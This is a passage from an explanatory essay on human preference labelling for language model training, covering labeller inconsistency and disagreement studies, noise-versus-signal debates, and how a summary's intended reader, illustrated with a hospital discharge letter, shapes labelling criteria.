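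Slips alone could produce almost as many disputed pairs as there are in MultiPref. Suppose that all labellers wanted the same thing and each picked the wrong completion one time in ten. Four labellers would all choose the same side in 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 66% of pairs and split on the other 34%, compared with 39% in MultiPref. The share of disputed pairs is therefore weak evidence of different preferences, and that share also grows with the number of people who judge each pair. Kappa is more informative. With the same one-in-ten slips, any two labellers would agree 82% of the time, for a kappa of 0.64. The 0.268 in MultiPref is a weighted kappa and not strictly comparable, but it is so much lower that occasional slips are unlikely to explain it. Either labellers wanted different things or their choices were much less reliable than in this example.

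### Whether one person gives the same answer twice

Telling these two possibilities apart requires asking the same person again, as survey researchers have done for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which compared people's answers to the same political question months apart and found that they were often barely related. Converse argued that many of these people had no opinion and answered anyway.

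Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference data has the same defect. They sort labellers' answers into four types. In a *non-attitude*, the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Their standard example is a score of 10, 50 or 100 for a greeting. In a *constructed preference*, the person forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One labeller gave 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. In a *measurement artifact*, the labelling process has failed, as when someone gives 91 to a completion that just repeats the user's words. A *genuine preference* reflects the person's real tastes or values, even if these are somewhat unsettled.

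The researchers propose four tests to tell these apart. Temporal consistency is whether a person gives the same answer to the same item at different times. Framing consistency is whether the answer survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone. Order consistency is whether it survives swapping which completion comes first. For each of these, a labeller's result is:

consistency = repeats with |s₁ − s₂| ≤ t / all repeats

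Here s₁ and s₂ are the person's two scores for an item, and t is the largest difference that still counts as the same answer, such as 15 points out of 100. For a choice between two completions, the answers have to match, and someone who guesses will score about 0.5. The fourth test, cross-item consistency, measures whether a person's scores on different items about the same value correlate.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often one person's scores conflict by searching two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. In PRISM, people score models' answers by how much they like them. In PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts by how harmful they are. The researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as a conflict, and found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (35.7%).

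They then narrowed the PRISM conflicts to 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In PluriHarms, they looked at prompts that made the same request in different words. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

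### How far people's answers vary on comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms collect scores, whereas most preference data consists of choices between completions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat such choices. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 (68%), including 17 of the 29 where their first preference was slight (59%) and 34 of the 46 where it was strong (74%). Participants could also rate the answers about the same, so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. Even so, one might have expected more consistency from people judging answers to their own questions.

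Two labellers with identical preferences can still disagree. Suppose each picks the completion they prefer 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time. Each would repeat their own earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, and they would agree with each other in 68% too. An observer might mistake the other 32% for a difference in taste. To show that labellers want different things, we need to show that they disagree with each other more often than each disagrees with their own earlier choices.

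Labellers sometimes disagree because they have different standards, which each of them applies fairly consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, but different people's ratings were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the kind of similarity. Judging similarity may well be easier than deciding which answer one prefers, though, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four other labelling tasks in which people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

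### Why consistency tests miss a criterion read differently

Suppose two labellers compare the same 20 pairs of answers for helpfulness, and in each pair one answer is more informative and the other more comforting. One labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and always picks the more informative answer, while the other takes it to mean supportive and always picks the more comforting one. Each labeller makes the same choices a month later, and again when the order of the answers is swapped. Asking which answer assists the user better doesn't change their choices either, because each interprets "assists" in their own way. Each labeller's choices are also consistent across topics. Both therefore pass all four tests, even though they disagree on every pair.

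The tests fail here because each compares a person with themselves, but the difference is between people. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend other methods, including interviewing labellers about what they took the criterion to mean. They also recommend differential item functioning, a statistical method that matches people from different groups who give similar answers overall and looks for items they still answer differently. If two groups agree on most items but disagree whenever one completion is warm and uninformative, they probably differ over what the criterion covers.

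Even this might not distinguish a different reading of the instructions from a different taste, since a labeller who prefers comforting answers would make the same choices as one who thinks the instructions ask for them. Asking the labellers is more direct. Both can probably pick the more informative answer if told to, but the one who had read the instructions differently will feel that they are now clear, while the one who prefers comforting answers will feel that they now ask for the wrong thing.

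### Problems with the repeated scores, and the researchers' replies

The figures for PRISM and PluriHarms should be read with more caution than their prominence in the paper suggests. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, 135 involved identical prompts but only 65 involved identical answers. In the other 70, the person had scored different answers to the same prompt, and may have been right to score them differently. The paper doesn't report how many identical answers people scored consistently, so we can't calculate a rate from the 65. An appendix also gives a rate of 55% for a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, at the same threshold for similar prompts. The result evidently depends a great deal on how the pairs are selected.

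The 35.7% for PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that three pairs made equivalent requests and four didn't. In one of those four, one prompt is about how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other is about how to do the same with 14- to 16-year-olds. The researchers expected people to rate the request about younger children as more harmful. By the definitions in the appendix, 106 of the 240 supposed conflicts are cases where people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

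On the three equivalent pairs, which give a fairer figure, 29% of people's paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. Even here, equivalence is a matter of judgement. The average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, and the prompt that mentions ignoring alarms scored higher. Random differences should have cancelled out, so many people may have reacted to a real difference in how reckless the request sounds. The researchers concede that any change of wording could be meaningful, and that a single person decided which prompts were equivalent and which should score higher.

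How often conflicts appear also depends partly on the choice of a 15-point threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues defend it as roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores. They also tried thresholds adjusted to how much each person's scores usually varied. On wider pools of pairs than those in the main results, the share of conflicts in PRISM fell from 54% with the 15-point rule to 21% with the strictest adjusted rule, and in PluriHarms it fell from 37% to 15%. The researchers emphasise that conflicts remained at every threshold.

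The classification into four types rests on just 44 cases, and some people contributed more than one. The three scores for "Hello" alone make three conflicting pairs. The researchers report that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that their types are meaningful. But they had classified cases as non-attitudes partly because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about such content, so the link was bound to appear. Someone might instead give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, 50 because there is nothing to judge, and 10 because the model has done almost nothing. That person would have changed their mind about how to use the scale rather than about the greeting. The researchers describe their classifications as interpretations, since nobody can observe what the labeller was thinking.

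Inattention is the obvious rival explanation. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that asking people to judge items again can pick up carelessness, distraction and standards that slip as they tire. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts persist among labellers who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that conflicts depend on content and wording, which random lapses wouldn't. The point about attention checks is good, though their paper gives no separate figures for those labellers. The point about content is weaker, because people are surely more likely to stop paying attention when the item is a routine greeting, so inattention would produce the same pattern.

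Filtering out inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. It describes people whose scores had a relatively large spread within themes, such as privacy. For each theme, the PluriHarms researchers compared the spread of a person's scores with the spread they would expect if they picked the same number of that person's scores at random. But prompts about privacy can be mild or serious, so a labeller who carefully separates them will have a larger spread than one who scores them all near 100. This might help explain why the labellers who counted as consistent gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers take the gap as a sign that inconsistency isn't random noise, because it goes with more permissive judgements of harm.

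The filter also removes the half of the labellers whose inconsistency is above the median. In the appendix's simulation, which repeatedly draws five labellers for each prompt, using only the consistent half flips the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flips it on 11. If the 18.6% refers only to the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent half flips the verdict on only 11% of them. Either way, removing a random half of the labellers would also change some verdicts, especially where opinion is evenly divided. A comparison with random removal would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

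Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that better statistical models of noise could solve the problem. They accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that one can measure and train on. But they argue that these models still don't distinguish between people who weigh real considerations differently on different days, people who have no preference, and people who react to irrelevant wording. To the objection that errors average out over many labels, they reply that averaging won't remove errors that lean one way. They agree that it is still unknown whether filtering improves a trained model.

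The paper shows that people sometimes give very different scores to identical text, and that some people are sensitive to small changes in wording. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary preference data, or how often it happens because labellers have no preference rather than because they weren't paying attention.

### Whether disagreement is noise or signal

Researchers have long argued about whether to remove disagreement or keep it. The older approach assumes that every item has one true label and that labellers' mistakes obscure it. Developers who take this approach use a majority vote, have labellers discuss items until they agree, or leave out the items with the most disagreement. Dawid and Skene's more elaborate method, from 1979, estimates the true labels and each labeller's error rate together. But if each item has only one true label, someone who consistently holds a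 minority view ends up with a high error rate, as a careless labeller does. Xu and Jurgens describe a gradual move away from methods that assume one true label, towards models that predict what each labeller, or each group of labellers, would say.

At the other extreme, one can keep every label on the grounds that no opinion is more correct than another. This preserves minority views but also wrong clicks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* instead sets aside labels that people gave for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface, and treats the remaining variation as worth keeping.

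Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement between labellers depends on how subjective the task is. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Deciding what an unclear photograph shows allows some reasonable disagreement. Identifying sexist language requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so disagreement is mostly signal, but not entirely, because people make mistakes in every task. Kraus and Kroll consider judging what makes a good meeting summary a subjective task.

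They also warn against defining categories in a way that suppresses disagreement. They recount a study in which researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using categories designed to produce high agreement. Agreement was high, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

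Kraus and Kroll's scale is useful, but a single comparison of summaries falls at more than one point on it. Anyone can check whether the post says fleas have become resistant to Comfortis, but no check will show whether that mistake is worse than leaving Comfortis out. The experts in *SummEval* agreed much more about factual consistency than about relevance when rating the same summaries. So it seems better to ask whether disagreement is noise or signal for each criterion, or even each dispute, than for a whole task.

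*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that estimates how competent each labeller is, but allows different groups of labellers to have different true labels. The method therefore preserves differences between groups, and can still discount a labeller who disagrees with the rest of their own group. This works only if the members of each group share a view. Xu and Jurgens caution that belonging to a demographic group doesn't reliably predict how an individual will label, particularly on topics that aren't very socially charged. For example, a preference for short summaries may well be unrelated to age or gender, in which case the method could wrongly treat a stable preference as incompetence.

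Zhang and colleagues' work supports the view that disagreement is signal, and Ghafouri and colleagues' work is a reason to doubt it. The two don't directly conflict, because Zhang's team studied different people who each judged a pair once, while Ghafouri's team studied individuals who judged something more than once. If several people each judged the same pairs twice, researchers could measure how much of their disagreement remains after allowing for how often they contradict themselves.

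### Finding the case and choosing the remedy

A developer can get this information by repeating only some of the items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. In their example, 10,000 labels at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge an individual. This seems optimistic, because a labeller who matches their earlier choice on 16 of 20 pairs could have a long-run match rate between about 58% and 92%. The repeats give a more dependable estimate of how consistent the whole group is.

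Labellers can also report some problems. In one emotion dataset, they could mark an item as very unclear instead of labelling it, and did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend options such as "unsure", so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. Kraus and Kroll suggest that, when labellers still disagree about a pair during a small pilot, they be asked whether the cause is a mistake, a flaw in the task or instructions, or a real difference of judgement.

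The table gives a remedy for each case. Recording both views leaves open whose values a model should follow, which is a separate decision.

| Case | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or missed error | Not noticing that a summary gets Comfortis wrong | The labeller withdraws the choice after rechecking | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous prompt | "Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server" | Labellers agree once they know what the user wants | Clarify the prompt and collect new labels |
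| Different tastes | 356 or 53 words about necklaces | Each person's choices are stable, and they don't mind others getting the other version | Record both views, with the reader each one suits if known |
| Different values | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | Choices are stable, and people object to anyone getting the other version | Record both views and the reasons for them |
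| Criterion read differently | "Helpful" as informative or as supportive | Each person is consistent, but their definitions differ | Rewrite the criterion and collect new labels |
| No settled preference | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | The same person's answer changes on a repeat, with no error to correct | Drop the item, or record that the labeller is unsure |

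## How the intended use decides the labelling criteria

When labellers read "helpful" in two ways, a developer can rewrite the criterion, but first has to decide which reading it should express, and can't decide that from the labels. For example, a student who has failed an exam and must register for the retake by midnight needs the rules, while one who has just opened the results may need reassurance. Similarly, whether one summary is better than another depends on who will read it, what for and in what setting.

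### Why no summary suits every purpose

The computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones argued this in *Automatic summarising* (1998), two decades before the Reddit project. She called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a misleading goal. Readers differ in what they know and need, so she saw no reason to expect one text to serve them all even moderately well. A plain condensation of the source has the same problem, because it relies on its readers knowing as much about the subject as the source's readers did. Readers of a scientific paper's abstract usually do, but a patient reading a condensed version of a letter from one doctor to another does not.

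She sorted the influences on a summary into three groups:

- Input factors describe the source: its length, structure, language and genre, how much knowledge it assumes, and whether it is one document or several.
- Purpose factors describe the situation, the audience and the use. A reader might use a summary to find a document, preview it, replace it, remember it or decide whether to read it.
- Output factors describe the summary: how much of the source it covers, whether it has headings, and whether it reports what the source says, only names the topics, or passes judgement.

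Designing a summary means choosing output factors that meet the purpose, given the input. Sparck Jones considered the purpose factors the most important and complained that researchers often did not state them.

Her worked example is a service that tells public librarians about new books by summarising reviews from literary weeklies. The librarians vary widely, and what other material they have is unknown. They may not have the original review, so the summary has to replace it, and they will use it to decide whether to buy the book. She concluded that the summary should cover the whole review, in short running text, and indicate what the reviewer discussed and what attitude they took. A labeller who didn't know all this might choose the summary that reveals more of the plot over the one that better helps a librarian decide whether to buy the book.

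"It is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for," she wrote. She suggested checking whether the librarians make the same purchases after reading the summaries as after reading the full reviews. This would measure usefulness directly, but it might take a large study, since prices also affect what libraries buy. A labeller's choice between two summaries can be treated as a prediction of the result of such a test, and it requires less work. Labellers can't make that prediction unless they know that librarians will use the summaries to decide what to buy.

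She admitted that the factors are hard to define and that people write summaries for future uses they can't fully foresee, so even a careful analysis using her scheme leaves some choices of criteria open. More than twenty years later, *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) reported that purpose factors still received little attention.

### How OpenAI's instructions changed with the task

Developers adapted their criteria in three OpenAI projects. Labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts on six qualities, from essence down to style. When Stiennon and colleagues moved on to news articles, labellers gave each summary separate marks, and the researchers asked them to give less weight to whether the summary matched the article's intent and how fluidly its sentences ran.

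The first change reflects a difference between the sources. Someone who posts on Reddit often wants something from the reader, such as tips for a first date, and a summary that drops the request has failed. A news article rarely asks its readers for anything. The researchers made the change about fluid sentences because the publisher had written its highlights as bullet points, and they didn't want labellers to penalise the highlights for that format. This made the experiment fairer, but it had nothing to do with what a newspaper reader wants. Anyone borrowing criteria from a published project should check whether each one served the reader or only the experiment.

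Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise whole novels in stages. It summarised short passages, then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and continued until one summary remained. Labellers judged each summary on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Mainly at the higher stages, they also judged abstraction, meaning how well a summary described larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. This makes sense because the early summaries had to pass events on to the next stage, and a passage of 600 tokens seldom reveals which events will matter later in the book. Each summary also had to follow on smoothly from the ones before it, since the next stage would join them together.

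Wu and colleagues also treated length differently. In the Reddit project, concision was one of six qualities and competed with coverage. The book labellers instead treated each summary's own length as its limit, and chose the summary that made better use of its limit. The researchers found that length had an insignificant effect on quality, whereas it had explained about a third of the Reddit project's gain from human feedback. An instruction can therefore remove a trade-off from the labels, but these labels leave open whether 100 or 200 tokens is the better length, which still matters to a reader in a hurry.

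Even accuracy depended on how the researchers had defined the task. Labellers checked each summary only against the text the model had received. At the higher stages that text was a set of summaries, so a summary that repeated an earlier mistake counted as accurate, though a person who wanted to know what happens in the novel would call it wrong. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge summaries against the book, but their models could take in only a limited amount of text, and checking against the book would have been harder for the labellers.

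The InstructGPT project changed its labelling priorities between training and evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors judged completions for a wide range of requests. When labelling training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. A more helpful answer with one false detail could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in evaluation. The researchers said the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about. To use it in training, they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, which depends on how risky the application is, and they left that for later.

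As an exception, the evaluation instructions also told labellers to choose the more helpful completion if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. A small error could therefore decide a comparison about medication but be outweighed by much greater helpfulness in one about holiday plans.

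Earlier in the project, labellers marked whether each completion was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, toxic sentences are harmful in a chatbot but can be useful for training a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a completion would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, which labellers can answer because the setting is specified.

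This evidence shows how experienced developers adapt their criteria, but not whether the adapted criteria produced better models. Testing that would require training models with two sets of criteria and having the intended readers compare the results.

### One hospital letter, two readers

Suppose a 70-year-old man goes home after five days in hospital with pneumonia. The hospital's two-page letter tells him to take amoxicillin, an antibiotic, until Sunday. His kidney function worsened during the illness, so the doctors stopped his ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can make this worse. His family doctor should test his kidneys within a week and decide whether to restart it. The hospital will arrange a chest X-ray in six weeks. A model has to summarise this letter once for the patient and once for the family doctor. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* already treats these as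 separate tasks. Models wrote summaries of about 300 words for health professionals and, in a second test, plain-language notes for patients.

Five questions produce most of the criteria:

| Question | The patient | The family doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it? | A tired man with no medical training | A doctor who wasn't at the hospital |
| What do they decide with it? | Which tablets to take and when to seek help | Whether to restart ramipril and which tests to order |
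| Which error costs most? | He keeps taking ramipril, or ignores a warning sign | Nobody does the blood test |
| What can they check? | His memory and the boxes of tablets at home | The full letter, his records and, by phone, the hospital |
| How much will they read? | Perhaps a page, more than once | The first few lines, unless something stands out |

Studies of family doctors (GPs) support the right-hand column. In *GP perspectives on hospital discharge letters*, GPs wanted the diagnosis, the medication, pending tests, what they themselves had to do, and a follow-up plan that lists who is responsible for each step. Some called it unrealistic for a hospital to request tests within about a week of discharge, so the blood test in the example is the kind of detail that gets missed. One GP interviewed for *General practitioners’ continuation and acceptance of medication changes at sectorial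 transitions* described reading the first three lines thoroughly, skimming the rest and then reading the conclusion. The others interviewed also wanted the key statements at the beginning or in the conclusion. GPs in that study and in *Designing a tool ensuring older patients the right medication* also asked for the reason for any change in medication. Without the reason, a doctor who reads that ramipril has stopped can't tell whether restarting it would be safe.

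The people who write discharge summaries may not know everything that GPs need from them. *What constitutes a high quality discharge summary?* compared the views of GPs with those of junior hospital doctors, who usually write the summaries. Both groups ranked accuracy first among a summary's general characteristics. But when they ranked its contents, 39% of the GPs and only 12% of the junior doctors put changes in medication first. Labelling criteria written by the hospital might therefore give those changes too little weight.

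Patients can judge whether a summary of their medical report is clear and useful to them, but a clinician has to judge whether it is true. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of 118 patient responses expressed confidence in understanding the original radiology report, against 98% for the AI-written summary. Radiologists judged that 100 of 120 summaries (83%) represented the findings extremely or very well, and rated the other 17% lower. Patients may feel they understand a summary when they don't, and they can't tell from its clarity whether it is accurate.

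The patient's summary must therefore say in everyday words which tablets to take and which to stop, list the signs that should send him back to hospital, and contain no errors that would change what he does. The family doctor's summary must open with the outstanding actions, with dates and the person responsible, and give the reason for each change in medication. Once a summary meets these requirements, labellers can weigh its other qualities against each other. The patient may accept a longer text in exchange for a kinder tone or a better explanation of pneumonia, and the doctor may accept clipped sentences in exchange for more detail about the hospital stay. Everyday wording barely matters to the doctor, and the patient has little use for the kidney results, which are essential for the doctor.

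Answering the five questions still requires judgement. Two developers could disagree about which error does the most harm, and a patient who used to be a nurse would fit neither column. But these are factual disagreements that asking patients and doctors can help settle, whereas developers who disagree about which summary is "better" have no fact to check.

Here are two accurate summaries of the letter:

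> **A.** You had pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. Take amoxicillin three times a day until Sunday. Do not take your ramipril for now, because your kidneys are still recovering. See your family doctor for a blood test within a week. You will also need a chest X-ray in six weeks. Get emergency help if you become more breathless or confused.

> **B.** Please repeat renal function within 1 week and decide whether to restart ramipril, held for AKI (creatinine 92 to 178, 131 at discharge). The hospital will arrange a CXR at 6 weeks. The patient was admitted with pneumonia and is on amoxicillin until Sunday.

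The patient should prefer A, because B omits the warning signs and doesn't tell him in words he would understand not to take his ramipril. (AKI is acute kidney injury, and CXR is a chest X-ray.) The family doctor should prefer B, because it begins with what the doctor has to do, says who will arrange the X-ray, and gives the levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A has no kidney results and doesn't mention that somebody must decide about the ramipril.

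If half the labellers imagine a patient reading the summaries and half imagine a doctor, the vote will be tied, and the dataset will look as though the labellers have different tastes when they only assumed different readers. Naming the reader in the prompt splits the disputed comparison into one for patients and one for doctors, and both are easy to judge.

Real readers differ in a similar way. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, parents and physicians at one hospital rated AI-written medical summaries, and parents found some summaries very helpful that physicians had rated unhelpful. Parents also rated helpfulness higher overall, so part of the gap could be leniency. Asking both groups to choose between the same two summaries would show whether they prefer different ones.

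### Requirements that other qualities can't offset

A kind tone can make up for an extra sentence, but not for telling the man to take ramipril. Labellers can apply this distinction by checking the requirements first. If only one summary meets them, the labeller chooses it. If both do, the labeller weighs the remaining qualities, as in the earlier arithmetic with coverage and concision. If neither does, the labeller should record that as well, because a choice alone wouldn't show that both are unusable.

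A single weighted total isn't enough, because a high total can hide the absence of something the reader needs. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) developed a scoring scheme for letters between doctors. They took 43 criteria from earlier research on what recipients want, reduced them to 12 items, and gave more weight to items that the people they consulted had rated as relevant and agreed about. The plan for treatment and tests after discharge is worth 14% of the total, slightly less than the 14.8% for spelling, grammar and language together. A letter with no plan could therefore score 86%, well above the weighted average of 77% for the 20 real letters in the study. This matters less for the study's purpose, which was to help hospitals review and improve their letters. But a developer who used the same total to choose between completions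 would sometimes reward a well-written letter that had no plan for the doctor to follow.

Stiennon and colleagues capped the accuracy mark at 5 out of 7 for any summary that said something absent from the post, however small the addition. This was only a partial safeguard, because labellers gave the overall mark separately and the cap did not apply to it.

How strict to be also depends on the reader. For *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated versions of 20 cardiology letters that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had rewritten for patients. When the model rewrote the whole letter at once, the experts agreed in 85% of 60 ratings that the result was correct and in 78% that it was complete. When it worked section by section, the figures were 80% and 92%. The drop in correctness is only three ratings and could be chance. The section-by-section version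 would probably score higher on a weighted total of correctness and completeness. But with either method, in at least 15% of ratings the expert did not agree that the text was correct, and a patient can't tell which letters those were. If correctness were a strict requirement, a clinician would have to check each text for it before anyone compared completeness.

If every criterion is a requirement, nearly every completion fails at least one, and the comparisons no longer separate good completions from bad ones. A requirement also needs a threshold. For example, writing "about 130" for a creatinine of 131 is strictly inaccurate but harms nobody. In most cases, a workable test is whether the error would change what the reader does, so the criteria need to specify who the reader is.

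### Criteria written by doctors and lawyers

Medicine has gone furthest in writing criteria for particular uses. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. Physicians wrote its rubrics, which are labelling criteria split into items that a person or model scores one by one. The rubrics cover seven themes and five aspects of quality. The survey reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Those results describe models from 2025 or earlier. Measuring worst-case performance is still useful where a single bad answer can injure someone, because an average can hide the most important failures.

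Expert authors don't guarantee agreement, even on a narrow task. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write criteria for 823 cases in which an AI system turns a recorded consultation into notes for the patient's medical record. For each case, two clinicians independently compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric with weighted items. A language model then scored notes against the rubric:

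score = 100 × (sum of weight × degree to which the note meets the item) / (sum of weights)

The degree runs from 0 to 1. A rubric counted as valid only if its author's best note scored above the worst in all three scoring runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed, and the researchers used 1,646 of them, two per case. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 83%, but the test had already excluded any rubric that put them in the wrong order.

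Every rubric had to include one item on whether the note was complete relative to the conversation and another on whether it repeated what the record already contained. The second item is an example of a criterion that comes from the intended use. Anyone reading the new note has the record open, so repetition wastes their time, whereas a patient taking the note home might need the same information again.

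Shah and colleagues then ranked ten notes per case by each clinician's rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. In the later versions of the system, tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, the share of note pairs that two rubrics put in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, or about 70%. The researchers in the Reddit project agreed with each other about as often (73%), on posts that need no expert knowledge. The comparison is loose, partly because the later notes were mostly good, with median scores around 95%, and good notes are harder to rank. Tau between a clinician's rubric and one written by a language model was similar to tau between two clinicians' rubrics, at 0.42 to 0.46. Several members of Shah's team work for Canvas Medical, which makes the system they tested.

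Bentheim and colleagues asked five physicians to score the 20 discharge letters independently, without practising together first. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45. Gwet's AC2, whose correction for chance is less sensitive to bunched scores, was 0.76. The two measures differed most on language and clarity, where alpha was 0.02 and AC2 was 0.88. Almost every letter scored well on language, so the physicians' marks were close together, but the physicians didn't agree on which letters were better written. A developer comparing similar letters would learn little from this criterion, even if clear language is important to the reader.

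The two GPs among the five gave average scores of 77% and 87%. Some of that gap may be because one marks more strictly than the other, which wouldn't affect a choice between two letters. Even so, readers in the same profession can have different standards.

*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) uses 46 yes-or-no questions to check whether a discharge summary contains what the next people caring for the patient need. On 50 summaries, five language models agreed with a clinician on 74% to 81% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.40 to 0.50. Even specific questions evidently leave room for interpretation, or for mistakes by the models.

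The rule that a summary must add nothing to its source suits a model that summarises a finished discharge letter, but not one that drafts the letter. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that a hospital doctor writing the letter both condenses the record and adds conclusions and plans. If the rule were applied to a drafting model, it would penalise the follow-up plan, which is the part GPs most want.

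Legal summaries raise similar questions, but experts have judged them less often. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found that only 9% of the studies it examined used legal experts. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), legal experts checked summaries for several classes of error. Their agreement was substantial overall but rather low on language, even for eight summaries that a program had assembled from the judgment's sentences. They also had slightly different ideas of what counts as an error in legal reasoning, but found completeness easier to judge. In *SummEval*, by contrast, experts disagreed most about which content was important. Lawyers may share firm expectations about what a summary of a judgment should contain, as readers seem to do for headlines.

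A lawyer's role can also change the criteria. For *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), people read nine summaries of each of ten court decisions and rated how well they covered the key facts and the legal reasoning, and whether they favoured one side, such as the defence. Slant would be a fault in a summary for a judge, but a defence lawyer might want the arguments that help the client to come first. Leaving out the facts against the client would still be dangerous, because the other side will bring them up in court. The defence lawyer's criteria could therefore allow slant in the order and emphasis but require every key fact.

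### When an assistant has no single use

A general assistant has no particular reader. The same model answers the patient, the doctor and the student who failed the exam, so its developer can't choose one set of answers to the five questions that suits them all. Developers can deal with this in several ways, each of which leaves a different part of the problem unsolved.

One option is to use general criteria, such as InstructGPT's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. These apply to any request but don't specify its purpose, so labellers have to guess what the user wanted. Even so, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers in the Reddit project, and over a much wider range of tasks. A separate group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time, so careful selection doesn't fully explain the agreement.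 But labellers can agree because they all imagine the same user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the labellers hadn't written the prompts and could be wrong about what the user intended.

Another option is to write separate criteria for each type of request, such as summaries or medical questions. These can set stricter requirements where errors are dangerous, and experts in each field can write them. Shah and colleagues went further and used separate criteria for every case, which is expensive when clinicians write them. They estimate that rubrics written by a language model cost about a thousandth as much. However, the type of request doesn't identify the reader. "Summarise this hospital letter" is the same type of request whether the summary is for the man with pneumonia or his doctor.

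The remaining option is to find out the user's context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 requests from datasets used to compare models. A language model classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some in more than one group. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. For 1,881 of the requests, the researchers had language models write follow-up questions with possible answers, and picked one answer to each question as the user's context. They then asked people to compare completions with and without this context.

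Labellers who saw the context agreed with each other about 3 to 5 percentage points more often and relied less often on surface qualities such as style. In some cases, the context reversed the ranking of two models. The improvement in agreement is smaller than the discharge-letter example might suggest. Its cause is also uncertain, because labellers who saw the context had to check each completion against every stated need before choosing, which might raise agreement by itself. The contexts were invented, so the study doesn't show that real users were happier with the preferred completions.

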